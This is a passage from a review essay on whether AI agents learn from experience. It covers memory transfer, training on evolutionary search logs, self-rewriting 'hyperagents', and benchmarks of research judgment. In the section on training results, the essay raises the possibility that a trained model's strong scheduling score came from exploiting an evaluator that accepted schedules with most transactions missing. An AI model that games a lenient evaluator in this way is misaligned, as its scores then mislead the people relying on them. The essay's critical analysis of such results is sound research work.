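
If p⁵ is 23.3%, p is about 0.75, and the agent would pass about 45% of all assignments, close to the actual 47.7%. The best system's results therefore look much like those of an agent that gets neither better nor worse as it goes along.

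This doesn't prove that it learned nothing, because if the later assignments are harder, an agent would have to improve to keep a steady pass rate. But an agent reaches the fifth assignment mostly in tasks that suit it, which would make its later results look better even without learning. A direct test would give an agent the fourth assignment twice, once with its notes from the first three and once without them, with the same files both times. The exam allows this because a test can start at any of the five assignments and supply the files it needs.

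*Continual Learning Exam* also divides learning into five tiers. On the fourth, an agent designs its own investigations of an assigned problem, and on the fifth it also chooses the problem. Current systems such as OpenAI's Codex are on the first tier, where fixed rules govern what an agent stores and reuses. They show some signs of the second, where the agent decides this itself.

### What makes a lesson help or harm

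A lesson from one task carries over to another only if the two tasks are alike in whatever made the lesson work. Labels such as "PDF work" or "coding" are a poor guide to this similarity. Two jobs that used the same file format needed different skills, while advice from a contest problem was useful for fixing a web framework. Advice to write tests carries over widely because it requires only that the code can be run. Advice to write a whole file in one command works only when there is no existing file to overwrite.

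Current systems have difficulty recognising this kind of similarity. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, an agent solved 63.0% of tasks across three benchmarks when the scaffold picked the memories with the most similar text. It solved 59.8% when a language model chose the best three memories from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when the model rewrote the memories to suit the new task. Without memory, it solved 58.4%. The language model methods probably did worse than text matching because nobody can tell at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know halfway through.

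Abstraction helps because it removes details that are wrong for the new task, although the effect may be modest. In the same study, the most general insights did only 1.1 percentage points better than the most specific ones. An abstract lesson can also be wrong, and the error is then harder to notice than a command that crashes. Generalising from several cases is safer. Belikova and colleagues used four systems to improve the skills for presentations and spreadsheets, with each system learning from either one task or up to five. In all eight comparisons, the version that learned from more tasks did better on new ones, although each skill was tested on only three new tasks. The larger sets also contained more experience, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from variety.

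Even a good collection of lessons will contain some that don't suit the current task, so an agent must be able to ignore them. When Tang and colleagues put all of MSCE's experience into one unsorted memory, the agent did worse than one with no memory in three of five fields. When they kept the sorted memory but removed the filter that checks whether a skill applies, results fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points in every field.

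An agent can reject a bad lesson much more easily when an evaluator scores each step. If HASTE follows poor advice and its validation score drops, it undoes the change and loses only some time and tokens. The agent that overwrote the C++ files had no such score. To avoid the mistake, it would have had to look at the files first and realise that its memory of the R program didn't apply.

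## Training models and search procedures on many problems

A stored lesson helps only if the system finds it at the right moment and recognises that it applies. Training could avoid this problem by building experience into the base model, so the system doesn't have to look it up. ThetaEvolve's small model did better on several problems after training on circle packing alone. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained models on hundreds of problems at once.

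They argue that in systems such as OpenEvolve, the skill of improving a solution lies mostly in the scaffold. They wanted the model itself to learn which part of a program to change, how to change it, and when to go back.

### From search logs to training examples

The method has four steps:

1. Collect 371 problems that a program can score automatically. They include mathematical constructions, programming contests, numerical routines to speed up, code for graphics chips, and formulas to fit to data.
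2. Run OpenEvolve on each problem with a large *teacher* model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion weights. At each step, the teacher sees an earlier program and writes a new one. This produced 172,997 steps.
3. Filter the steps. Lee and colleagues removed those without a reliable score, those that broke a working program or failed to repair a broken one, and those that were too long. Of the 156,731 that remained, 39.4% improved on the earlier program, 19.2% made no difference, and 41.3% made the score worse.
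4. Train small open models, with 2, 4, 8 and 9 billion weights, to reproduce the improving steps.

Lee and colleagues held back 16 problems from training and used only one of the three runs on each of the others, which left 30,445 examples. Without these cuts, formula-fitting problems would have supplied about 60% of the examples.

One problem in the collection is to find the lowest point of a bumpy mathematical function, starting with a program that tries random points. A training example for it might look like this, with full code in place of the descriptions:

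| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input: problem | Find the lowest value of sin(x)cos(y) + sin(xy) + (x² + y²)/20, with x and y between −5 and 5 |
| Input: program to improve | Tries 1,000 random points and returns the best |
| Input: its score and feedback | Lowest value −1.48, no errors |
| Input: an earlier program | Tries 200 random points, lowest value −1.31 |
| Output: new program | Tries 500 random points, then takes smaller and smaller random steps from the best one |

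This step can become a training example if the new program reaches −1.52, but not if it reaches only −1.40. The example doesn't include the new score, so the model learns to write this kind of program when it gets this kind of input.

### An average with one very large gain

Lee and colleagues ran the trained and untrained models in OpenEvolve for 100 steps on each of 22 held-out problems. They report an average gain of 10.22% from training. The table shows how much the gain varied. The first column of results covers ten problems in mathematics, algorithm design and computer systems, and the last gives the average score out of 100 on six programming contest problems.

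| Model size | Average gain | Packing 26 circles | Hadamard problem | Contest score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.56% | 22.51% | −16.22% | 0.00 → 6.12 |
| 4 billion | 3.40% | 7.50% | −61.96% | 14.52 → 31.97 |
| 8 billion | 3.17% | 1.39% | 10.92% | 24.21 → 24.56 |
| 9 billion | 10.24% | 65.09% | 21.00% | 32.46 → 46.01 |

The headline figure seems to describe only the largest model, and only these ten problems. The average for all four models is about 4.6%.

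Most of the largest model's average gain also comes from one problem, circle packing. Its average gain on the other nine is about 4%. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model scored only 1.17 on circle packing, less than the untrained 2-billion-parameter model's 1.25, so it may have had an unlucky run. After training it reached 1.94, still far below the record of about 2.64. Lee and colleagues give one score for each model on each problem, with no margin of error.

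The Hadamard problem is to fill a square grid with 1s and −1s so that its determinant, a number calculated from the whole grid, is as large as possible. The 4-billion-parameter model raised the starting program's score from 0.143 to 0.384 before training, but only to 0.146 after training. The decline could be due to negative transfer or a bad run, and only repeated runs could distinguish the two.

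Some of the gains are also hard to interpret. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 74% on a problem about scheduling database transactions and beat Gemini 3 Pro's score in the same scaffold. But Oved and colleagues found that the evaluator for a similar task accepted schedules with most of the transactions missing, so someone should check whether the model's program schedules all of them.

Lee and colleagues also increased the number of training problems from 15 to 355, which improved results on held-out problems by 14.1% on average, although their published curves cover only three of those problems. This is consistent with variety mattering more than repetition. However, 355 problems also supply many more examples than 15 do, unless the researchers kept the total constant, and they don't report whether they did. Training one model on 1,000 examples from 15 problems and another on 1,000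 examples from 355 would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Learning from steps that failed

A researcher learns from failed experiments as well as successful ones, so it might seem wasteful to discard the 60% of steps that brought no improvement. But adding them to the ordinary training made the 8-billion model worse than it had been before any training:

| Training | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
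|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4036 | 1.5177 | 0.8980 |
| Improving steps only | 0.3812 | 1.5154 | 0.9001 |
| All steps | 0.4921 | 1.5186 | 0.8789 |
| Improving steps, then preference training | 0.3816 | 1.5089 | 0.9146 |

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, including their mistakes, because the examples don't mark which steps are wrong.

*Preference training* does use this information. Lee and colleagues trained the model to make improving steps more likely and worsening steps less likely. They tested this on the 4-billion and 8-billion models, using the three problems in the table and the contest problems. Seven of the eight results improved, and the 8-billion model's result on the Erdős problem got very slightly worse.

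This part of the study is closest to research judgment, because the model has to learn something about which changes are worth making, but Lee and colleagues measured only the programs it wrote afterward. A more direct test would show the model two proposed changes to a program for a held-out problem and ask it which will score higher.

### The distillation objection

All the training examples came from a model with at least 40 times as many weights as the models trained on them. Training a small model on a larger one's output, known as *distillation*, usually makes the small model better at whatever the large one does well. The trained models may therefore have learned what good optimisation code looks like but little about how to conduct a search.

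The two examples of transfer that Lee and colleagues describe fit either explanation. On one contest problem, the trained 9-billion-parameter model combined techniques from recommender systems and numerical optimisation, while the untrained model kept using a single technique. The score rose from 55 to 86. On an image-processing task, the trained model replaced the SciPy software library with JAX, which is faster. Lee and colleagues suspect it learned this from the many training examples that use JAX. A small model could learn to use JAX from any collection of good programs written by a larger model, whether or not they came from a search.

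One control would remove the search but keep the teacher, the problems and the number of examples the same. The teacher would write solutions directly from each problem description, and a small model would train on the best of them. If this model did just as well in OpenEvolve, the gain would come from ordinary distillation.

Another control would remove the teacher by having the small model run its own searches on the 355 problems and train on its own improving steps. Any gain on held-out problems then could not come from a stronger model's knowledge. ThetaEvolve's much smaller test had no teacher, since its model trained on its own attempts.

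It would also help to know how well the teacher does on the held-out problems. Its weights were fixed, so working through 371 problems did not make it better at searching. If a trained model beat its teacher on new problems, simple copying would be a less likely explanation for its performance.

By Lee and colleagues' standard, a model that has really acquired the skill should keep its improvement when the scaffold is removed. However, all their experiments use a scaffold, and most use OpenEvolve, which also produced the training examples. They acknowledge that the models may do less well in a different scaffold.

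### How new the held-out problems were

Several test problems closely resemble problems in the collection. The tests include the first and second autocorrelation inequalities, and the collection includes the third. Another test, from a programming contest, is to draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible, and the collection contains a version of this problem from another benchmark. Lee and colleagues don't say which 16 problems they held back, so the models may have been trained on these similar problems.

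Training doesn't seem to have helped much on the fish problem, where the four models' results changed by between −0.15% and 1.80%. The contest problems are a better test of new material, because five of the six were recent additions to their benchmark. The 9-billion-parameter model improved on five of the six, but the 8-billion-parameter model improved on only one. However, 172 of the problems in the collection came from the same benchmark, so the trained models could have become familiar with its format.

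Lee and colleagues also claim that their training prepares a model for test-time training. They tested this with an open reproduction of TTT-Discover. They report a 3.2% improvement on the Erdős problem in the text, but the scores in their table are 0.380948 with the earlier training and 0.380956 without it, a difference of about 0.002%. On two circle-packing problems, models with and without the earlier training reached the same score to six decimal places. The earlier training on other problems made no visible difference once the model had trained at length on the problem itself.

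### Evolving one set of rules for many problems

A search can also produce programs that work on several problems while the base model stays the same. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called MECo. The programs are *heuristics*, fast rules that usually give good but not perfect answers.

One of the two families of problems is vehicle routing, where trucks must serve every customer over the shortest total distance. Four constraints can apply: trucks finish at their last customer instead of returning to the depot, some customers send goods back, deliveries have time windows, or routes have a maximum length. Each combination of constraints, including none, is a separate problem, so there are 16. MECo uses data from only the four problems with a single constraint. It is tested on the 11 problems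 with two or more constraints and the basic problem with none. The other family, factory scheduling, has the same structure.

In routing, each program is a rule for choosing the next customer. The search goes like this:

1. Evolve a separate population of rules for each of the four constraints.
2. Choose two populations and have the language model combine their rules into new ones for a problem with both constraints.
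3. Score each new rule on the data for each constraint separately and average the results, because the search has no data with both.
4. Repeat, using the combined populations as well as the original ones.
5. At the end, choose four programs that do well on different combinations, and make no further changes.

To choose pairs in the second step, MECo first looks for combinations it hasn't tried. Among those, it prefers populations whose rules already work fairly well on each other's problems. It measures this with the *transfer gap* from population A to problem B:

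gap = max(0, (cost of A's rules on B − cost of B's own rules on B) / cost of B's own rules on B)

Suppose the rules for time windows have an average cost of 0.90 on their own problem, and the rules for open routes have an average cost of 0.99 on that same problem, a gap of 10%. MECo averages the gaps in both directions. This is a more careful way to judge similarity than relying on labels such as "PDF work", because it tests whether one problem's solutions work on another. It helped only a little. Choosing pairs at random instead raised the average cost on unseen problems from 22.11 to 22.41 in routing, and from 1,474.4 to 1,475.3 in scheduling.

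The table compares average costs on the 12 unseen problems in each family. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations over three runs. MoH is the strongest of the eight earlier automated methods in the study.

| Method | Base model | Routing | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two hand-written rules | None | 23.69 | 1,548.6 |
| MoH | GPT-4o-mini | 22.55 ± 0.57 | 1,487.3 ± 11.9 |
| MECo | GPT-4o-mini | 22.11 ± 0.43 | 1,474.4 ± 1.1 |
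| MECo | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.84 ± 0.38 | 1,435.8 ± 25.1 |

MECo's lead over MoH is about 2% in routing, which is within the variation between runs, and 0.9% in scheduling. In a larger comparison with ten runs each, adding MECo's framework to two other methods improved their scheduling results by a statistically significant amount. So evolving rules on several problems together probably helps, though not by much. In scheduling, switching to a better base model helped about three times as much as switching from MoH to MECo.

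Two features of the test make the programs look more general than they are. First, each automated method's score is the best result among its four final programs, chosen using the test data, while each hand-written rule gets only one attempt. Someone with a new problem would have to try all four programs or guess which to use. Second, Xie and colleagues supply code that blocks illegal moves for every combination of constraints, so a rule that ignores time windows still produces valid routes, although they may be longer than necessary.

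Even so, MECo did better than the searches by Nguyen and colleagues, where reusing a finished program on a related routing problem usually made the results worse. Those programs came from a search on a single problem, while MECo selected its programs partly for how well they handled several constraints. This fits the statistical argument for learning from many problems.

Like FunSearch's bin packing rule, the programs MECo finds generalize to new problems, and they also work with new combinations of constraints. MECo itself, like FunSearch, doesn't generalize, so it would start again from nothing on a new family of problems, such as cutting shapes from sheets of steel.

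### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system could avoid starting from nothing by improving the way it searches. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that most self-improving agents rely on fixed, human-designed routines that often fail in new fields. They want agents that assess their own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and use the results to change how they learn.

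The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of its versions, chooses one to modify, and tests the result on programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success rate on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, rose from 14.2% to 30.7% over 80 rounds. Editing an agent is itself a programming task, so a version that programs better can also make better changes to itself.

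This advantage disappears in other fields, because getting better at reviewing papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed step, written by people and designed for programming, that turns the records of a task into instructions for what the agent should improve.

Zhang and colleagues removed these restrictions in a system of "hyperagents". A hyperagent is a single program that combines a *task agent*, which does the work, with a *meta agent*, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The hyperagent can't change the base model, the evaluator, the problems or the budget. In the main experiments, it also can't change the rule for choosing which version to modify next.

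They first ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out papers, the median accuracy over five runs rose from 0% to 71%. In the robot task, the system practiced only on rewards for walking forward and was then tested on writing a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The score on that test rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

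### Moving a meta agent to a new field

In the most useful test, Zhang and colleagues moved these agents to a field they had never worked in, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs, choosing each one by how much its descendants improved on it and giving more weight to gains in earlier generations. A gain of 0.10 in a direct descendant counted as 0.06, while the same gain three generations later counted as about 0.02.

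They then froze the meta agent and let it make 50 new task agents for grading. They also carried over each part of the hyperagent separately to find out which part mattered. The table shows the increase in the share of correct grades, where 1 would mean going from none correct to all correct.

| What carried over | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
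| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The worst run with a transferred meta agent beat the best run without transfer by a wide margin. This is the clearest evidence so far that a revised search procedure can help in a new field. In a similar test, the Darwin Gödel Machine's meta agents, adapted by hand for the first two tasks, produced a median gain of zero.

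Much of the gain may come from fixing the output format, though. The initial task agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, not because its underlying model couldn't grade mathematics. Even a program that gave every solution the same grade would score above zero if the evaluator could read its output. The transferred meta agents were much better at fixing the format, but the result doesn't show how much they improved the grading itself. Measuring that would require starting both the original and the transferred meta agents with a task agent whose output the evaluator can already read.

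Zhang and colleagues also started from a better grader, one with carefully written instructions that had scored 0.670. A transferred meta agent raised this to 0.700 over 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This is a modest improvement in grading itself, but the experiment did not compare the transferred meta agent with an untransferred one starting from the same grader.

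The advantage also shrank with a larger budget. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting cold reached 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sign that improvements may build up from one run to the next, but it is also consistent with no lasting benefit. By their estimates, an earlier 100-round run used about 84 million tokens, nearly as many as the 200 rounds of grading. With an equal total budget, the cold start could have run for almost twice as long.

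### Record-keeping or a sense of direction

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to two features that the hyperagents added to themselves. One is a performance tracker, which records each version's scores and compares the average of the last five with that of the previous five. The other is a lasting memory for conclusions and plans. Both are record-keeping tools, much like the log and notes that people built into LabBook. They are useful in almost any field because they don't depend on what the scores measure.

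The notes sometimes show judgment. In one run, a hyperagent noted that version 55 was the most accurate at predicting decisions on papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine the two. Two versions later, it found that the latest one accepted 94% of papers, concluded that it had overcorrected, and added stricter grounds for rejection. This was a reasonable response, but the base model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, could probably have made the same diagnosis before any of the runs if someone had shown it the same records. The hyperagent's contribution was to ensure that the records existed and that later versions read them.

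So the transferred meta agents probably benefited more from better engineering than from a better choice of direction. Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on reading the code. To test it, researchers could add a simple log and notebook to the original meta agent by hand, then give it the same 50 rounds. Record-keeping would explain the gain if this agent did as well as the transferred ones. If it did much worse, the transferred agents must contain something else of value.

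The hyperagents only partly controlled the direction of their search, because a fixed rule picked which version to modify. Zhang and colleagues let them change this rule only in preliminary experiments. *EvoX* describes a system that rewrites such rules to suit the problem and the stage of the search. This is closer to choosing a direction, since the rule determines whether the search keeps refining its best program or returns to a neglected one.

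EvoX evolves its strategy alongside the solutions to a problem, so a better score on that problem is evidence of adaptation within a run. To test whether the strategy transfers to other problems, researchers could freeze the final strategy from one problem, use it to start a search on an unrelated problem, and compare the results with those of a search using the original strategy. The test should also include strategies from earlier in the run, because a strategy suited to the end of one search might do badly at the start of another.

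## Measuring research judgment directly

The hyperagents that moved to grading mathematics may have improved mostly by fixing the format of their answers. A final score alone can't show whether judgment improved, because coding skill and good record-keeping can also raise the score. Research judgment consists of choosing problems, designing experiments, interpreting results and knowing when to stop. Several studies from 2026 try to measure it more directly, but each covers only some of these parts.

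### One model designs and another writes the code

TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, separates judgment from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The *Researcher*, the model under test, describes experiments in words and reads reports on them, but it can't write or run the code. The *Coder*, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, implements those descriptions. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder reports a failure instead of filling the gap itself. Two other models check that the Researcher doesn't dictate code and that the Coder's reports don't contain advice.

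The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published an unused example task. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts good text in each language. All nine languages count equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. A Researcher might have to decide whether its next experiment should filter out spam or repeat the Zulu pages.

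Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task. The experts used the same Coder under the same limits and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as efficiency in the use of computing:

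taste = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach it

If the expert reaches a score in 20 H100-hours and the model needs 40, the model's taste is 20/40, or 0.5. If the model needs only 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its taste is 4. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores, which both runs reached. When a model is far from the human level, Jaffe and Sherburn first compare it with another model and then convert the result.

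The table gives results for some of the models. The last column compares only the final scores, where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert baseline.

| Model | Taste (95% confidence interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
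| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

Only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1, so it is the only one of these models that clearly beat the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's taste can vary enormously between them. The comparison also somewhat favors the experts, because it sets each model's typical run against the best of several human attempts.

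The taste of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two measures can differ this much because progress usually slows late in a run. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way in the first 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that finishes at 90% has a taste of only 0.5, and a small improvement in its final score would raise its taste a lot. So Opus 5.5's taste of 2.30 means that it reached a good result much faster than the experts, not that its result was more than twice as good.

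The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied between identical experiments, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

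Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. It may reflect the tasks more than the models, since the tasks reward careful combination of known methods.

The tasks also come with a clear score, which many research problems lack. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the Researcher had to come up with its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these tasks. The result suggests that some of the measured taste depends on having a good evaluator, although the drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and no expert attempted the harder version.

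TasteVal doesn't test whether experience on other problems improves judgment. A model may learn a lot within its 40 hours, but it begins the next task without that experience. The rise from o1 to Opus 5.5 doesn't isolate this effect, because developers changed many things between models. TasteVal also doesn't test how well a model chooses problems.

A smaller experiment shows that the effects of other changes could easily be mistaken for the benefit of experience. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions, and listed conditions for cancelling an experiment. We would expect these habits from an experienced researcher, but the model had no new experience. Its taste rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

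### Predicting five experiments and choosing among them

In TasteVal, the agent sees only the results of experiments it decided to run. A researcher who picks a mediocre experiment over an excellent one may never find out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoids this problem by running every experiment.

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, each with its code. Every model worked on each paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments and specified what result would count as a success for each, such as a difference of at least five percentage points. It then estimated each experiment's probability of success and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. A separate agent tried to carry out all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and produced results for 412. Three models then judged whether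 each experiment was valid and how valuable it was.

#### Accuracy of prediction

Kanke scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that predicts a 70% chance of success scores 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

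The agents averaged 0.192. Predicting each paper's results from the overall success rate on the other six papers would have scored worse, at 0.240, so the agents' predictions contained some useful information about their experiments.

A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five proposals. The agent that designed the experiments had also read the code and searched the literature, but its Brier score was only 0.006 better, with an interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. This is roughly a before-and-after comparison, although the extra experience consisted of reading and concerned the same paper. The difference may also be small because, as Kanke points out, each proposal had to be detailed enough for a separate agent to carry out, and so may have given the fresh copy most of what it needed.

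Comparing the models is harder because each one predicts its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, 0.120, but it set demanding tests and only about 20% of them succeeded. Always predicting 20% would have scored about 0.16, so Astra's predictions did separate its likely successes from its likely failures. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, which is worse than the score of about 0.21 it would have got by always predicting its actual success rate of 29%.

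#### Quality of choice

The agents' first choice matched the experiment that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for picking at random. Always picking the experiment the agent had written down first would have scored only three percentage points lower than the agents' choices, with an interval on the difference from −8 to 15. The agents chose the experiment they wrote first in 47% of cases.

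The agents may still have judgment, since an agent may think of its best idea first, but their ranking didn't clearly add anything to the order in which they wrote the experiments. The experiments written first were also more obvious. Kanke had asked each model to list follow-up experiments to the paper, and 61% of the experiments written first appeared on one of those lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. First choices also succeeded more often than last choices, 47% compared with 29%. The agents seem to have favoured safe experiments, which can be a poor use of a budget if everyone already expects the result.

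Even the 38% is an uncertain measure of good choice, because all three judges were models and two of them were also being tested. The judges and the tested models may favor the same experiments for the same questionable reasons. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison.

The agents were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at ranking them. The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments valid, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers wouldn't have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced about two-thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way.

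rTaste gives the agents more freedom than TasteVal, since they decide what to ask about a paper, but a person still picks the paper. The agents start each one without any record of how their earlier predictions turned out. This would be easy to change. An agent that had seen the results of 30 of its own rankings might notice that it always prefers the first thing it writes.

### Learning from what other researchers cite

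A model could also acquire judgment from other people's work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on the research community's choices, as measured by citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. The model read the title and abstract of each, explained its reasoning, and earned a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

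The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, before and after this training. Each pair of papers was shown in both orders, and the model had to pick the right paper both times to be counted correct, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
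| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Other fields, after training on computer science only | 63.9% | 71.2% |

The gain carried over almost completely to later papers but was smaller in unseen fields. A version trained on all the fields reached 89.7% in mathematics, 81.2% in physics and 77.4% in the other fields. Training on computer science alone therefore achieved about a third to a half of the gain from training on all the fields, similar to the share of the gain that remained when SEDIMA's lessons were applied to another benchmark.

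An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, did no worse across all fields when trained only on computer science (81.8%) than when trained on everything (81.5%). But it had started lower, at 63.5%, and part of its improvement may have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which would help in any field. In the most extreme case, the smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far worse than random guessing, so much of its later improvement was probably not in taste.

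#### Popularity and quality

Citations measure popularity as well as quality. A paper may be cited often because it introduces a convenient dataset, joins a crowded field, or appeared just before its topic became fashionable. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the trained model bases its choice partly on "citation momentum" and on how quickly work in each area goes out of date. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it isn't the same as recognising good research.

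Tong and colleagues found that training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic and came from the same specialty and quarter. It also helped when the two papers had very similar topics. In these tests, the two Qwen3 models gained between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points. The author's fame and the popularity of the broad topic therefore can't explain everything the models learned.

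Training on citations also improved Qwen3-30B's accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions got better review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%. Reviewers are supposed to judge quality, so this is the best evidence against the objection, although fashion can affect reviewers too. A similar gain in predicting online attention is weaker evidence, because online attention is another form of popularity.

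This method would have the most trouble with unpopular ideas that later turn out to be right. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. A model that learned to avoid such papers would look accurate for years, and a laboratory that followed its recommendations would keep working on ideas that were already popular.

Judging a finished paper also differs from choosing an experiment, because an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, while someone planning an experiment has to choose without knowing the result. Tong and colleagues took a step towards the second task by training another model to propose ideas, using the first model to judge them. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an untrained model served as the judge during training, the figure was still 73.0%, so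 the learned taste accounts for only part of the improvement.

Nobody carried out these ideas. Kanke cites earlier work in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas, but the models' ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

Unlike TasteVal and rTaste, this study tests the same model before and after experience, including in fields the experience didn't cover. This makes it the most direct evidence so far that some part of research judgment can transfer. But the experience consisted of other people's papers with the answers attached. The model never ran a project, saw one fail, or had to decide what to do next.

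### Staying with a difficult question

Deciding what to do next is hard when nothing measures progress. An agent may drift towards questions that are easy to answer and come to treat them as important. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that's where they can see.

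Du and Chung's system, Station, has six agents that run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. They added two mechanisms to keep the agents on course. A *Supervisor* agent requires each of the others to submit a research proposal and stick to it for a set period, except in unusual cases. In *Meta Reflection*, each agent stops every 50 rounds to consider whether a human researcher would find its work important and whether it is giving up too early.

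To test Station, Du and Chung took the research questions from three published papers, withheld the findings and disabled web access. They counted how many of the original findings the agents rediscovered. One question was whether an AI system trained to solve box-pushing puzzles forms internal plans. On this question, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings with the two mechanisms and 57.9% without them. Projects lasted an average of 67.0 rounds with the mechanisms and 55.5 without.

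The longer projects aren't surprising, since the Supervisor forbids most changes of direction. The increase in findings is more informative. It was largest for findings that built on earlier ones. For example, an agent can try to change the puzzle solver's plan by altering its internal signals only after locating those signals. One agent had been studying how the puzzle solver represents walls until Meta Reflection led it to notice that walls have little to do with planning. It then applied the same method to the movable boxes.

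The comparison used three runs of each version on one question. It removed both mechanisms together, so it can't show which one helped. The version without them still recovered far more of the findings than other systems, which recovered at most 19.2% on the same question, so most of Station's advantage came from something other than these two mechanisms.

Making an agent stay with a direction is useful only if the direction is good. Du and Chung asked one of the original paper's authors to rate 24 agent proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they focused too much on minor details. On another of the three questions, about how networks store information over time, the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory, which gave them a score to raise, but the original paper explained how the memory works.

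In Station, people wrote the persistence into the rules, so the agents didn't learn it. Agents can inherit notes from earlier agents, but only within a run on one question. Du and Chung didn't test whether a group of agents that had finished one question would make better proposals on the next.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave an agent using Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, more money for computing, and access to the web. It couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

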